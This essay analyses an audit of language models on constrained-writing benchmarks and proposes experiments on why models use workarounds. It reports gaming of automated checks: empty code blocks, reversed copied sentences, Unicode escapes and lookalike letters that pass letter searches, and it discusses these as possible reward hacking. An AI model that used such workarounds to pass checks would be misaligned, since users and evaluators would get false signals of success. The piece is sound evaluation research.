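Vasileva's audit shows that recent models take shortcuts even without a mask. She examined the responses that passed her benchmark and found four kinds:

| Rule | Shortcut | How common |
|---|---|---:|
| Include a set number of code blocks | Leave the blocks empty | 82.4% of passes |
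| Make the sentence lengths read the same both ways | Repeat earlier sentences in reverse order | 19.4% of passes |
| Never repeat a word | Write characters as Unicode escapes | 10 cases |
| Follow two ordering rules that seem to conflict | Write only two sentences | 6 cases |

None of them concerns the letter ban. They also differ in how far they depart from the request.

Empty code blocks accounted for 50.7% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's passes on the code block rule and 100% of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.5's. The instruction asked only for a number of blocks, and an essay on a topic like renewable energy doesn't need any code, so the models may have done the minimum required. Vasileva describes the check as requiring non-empty blocks, which conflicts with her audit, and she doesn't explain why these responses passed.

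Reversed copies made up 83.3% of Llama 3.1 405B's passes and at most 8% of each Claude model's. These figures don't show how often each model tried the shortcut, because copies also make up a larger share of passes when a model rarely passes honestly. Suppose one model copies sentences in 5% of its responses and passes honestly in 1%, while another copies in 1% and passes honestly in 12%. Copies would make up 83% of the first model's passes and 8% of the second's, a tenfold difference, although the first copies only five times as often.

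**Unicode escapes** are the closest to a lipogram workaround. An escape spells out a character's code, so a program may treat a repeated word as new if one of its letters is written as an escape. Escapes could also defeat a letter check, because the escape for "e" is "\u0065", which contains no "e". They were very rare, with only ten cases.

The two-sentence answers are arguably correct. One rule requires the sentences to keep getting longer or shorter, and the other requires short and long sentences to alternate. If the first rule asks for increasing length, a short sentence followed by a longer one satisfies both. In that case the benchmark is wrong to treat the rules as contradictory.

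Vasileva says models take these shortcuts when many rules compete for their resources. Her example of reversed copying doesn't fit this explanation, because that prompt contained only one rule. Testing the explanation would require measuring how often models take shortcuts as the number of rules changes.

Vasileva doesn't mention letter bans in her audit, which is mildly reassuring because widespread misspelling would have been easy to notice. But she doesn't describe how she searched the responses, and a program looking for known patterns could miss an occasional misspelling like "villagrs'".

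### Whether "cheating" is the right word

Some of these outputs can reasonably be called cheating, because someone who asks for a story without "e" usually wants a readable story in real words. Lookalike letters are the clearest example, since the reader still sees an "e" and only the result of the automated check changes. A benchmark that counts such a text as a success overstates the model's ability, whatever led the model to produce it.

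Cheating normally means knowingly breaking a rule that one could have followed. That doesn't describe Mistral under a mask, because once the sampler had picked "vill", there might be no good word left to write. Melcer and colleagues also gave their raters a list of unacceptable workarounds, but prompted Mistral only to write "without using the letter".

Human writers take liberties too. Perec misspelled the title of *Les Revenentes*, and nobody accuses him of cheating. One difference is that his readers can see what he did. A model could be equally open by noting that it had dropped some letters, which would let the user decide whether that was acceptable. In a benchmark like Vasileva's, it could put the note outside the answer tags so that the note didn't break the ban.

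Training makes it harder to decide whether a workaround is cheating. A model might drop letters because this earned rewards during training, without representing the check or expecting a reward now. "Reward hacking" is a better term for this than "cheating" because it doesn't imply a motive. Even Vasileva, who says that models exploit gaps in the rules, calls Llama's copied sentences "a legitimate exploitation".

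Calling a workaround "cheating" seems justified if the model could have written a proper lipogram, understood that the workaround wasn't acceptable, and used it because it would pass the check. Neither Vasileva's audit nor the Mistral and *Gatsby* experiments establish all three conditions for any response. "Workaround" is the safer term because it describes the output without assuming why the model produced it.

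### Experiments that could separate the causes

Researchers could test these explanations by changing the prompt while leaving generation unmasked. They would need checks strict enough to distinguish proper lipograms from workarounds, and a model that sometimes produces each.

One version of the prompt would state the ban alone. Another would add the list of unacceptable workarounds that Melcer and colleagues gave their raters. Two further versions would keep that list and tell the model how the researchers will check its answer, either with a plain search for the letter or with a human reader. The explanations predict different results:

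| Change to the prompt | Inability | Literal reading | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the forbidden workarounds | More broken bans or refusals | More proper lipograms | Workarounds continue if the model expects a weak check |
| Announce a plain letter search | Little change | Little change | More workarounds |
| Announce a human reader | Little change | Little change | Fewer workarounds |

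The list has to appear in both of the last two versions. Otherwise, the mention of a letter search might lead a model to respond as if only the letter mattered, which would be another literal reading. About 200 responses per version would be enough to distinguish a workaround rate of 15% from one of 5%. Detecting smaller differences would require more responses.

A follow-up study could test inability more directly by showing the model a sentence containing one of its own workarounds and asking it to express the same meaning in correctly spelled words without the banned letter. If it usually succeeds, it had the necessary vocabulary, though it might still have been unable to find the words while writing a whole story.

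Impossible requests would also help, because any apparent success must be a workaround. For example, researchers could ask for the usual English word for the number 7, spelled correctly and without "e". Answering "I can't" would be honest, while "svn" would pass a letter check but break the spelling rule. Vasileva's impossible prompts can't serve this purpose. When a prompt bans "e" but requires "telephone", a Cyrillic "е" would pass the letter check but probably stop the program from finding the required word.

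Researchers could test the effect of training by taking two copies of one model and rewarding one for passing a plain letter check and the other for passing stricter checks as well. Both copies would train on the same prompts, and human raters would look for workarounds before, during and after training. If workarounds became more common only in the first copy, its reward would be the likely cause. Researchers could then retest both copies with a prompt that forbids workarounds to see whether they still use them.
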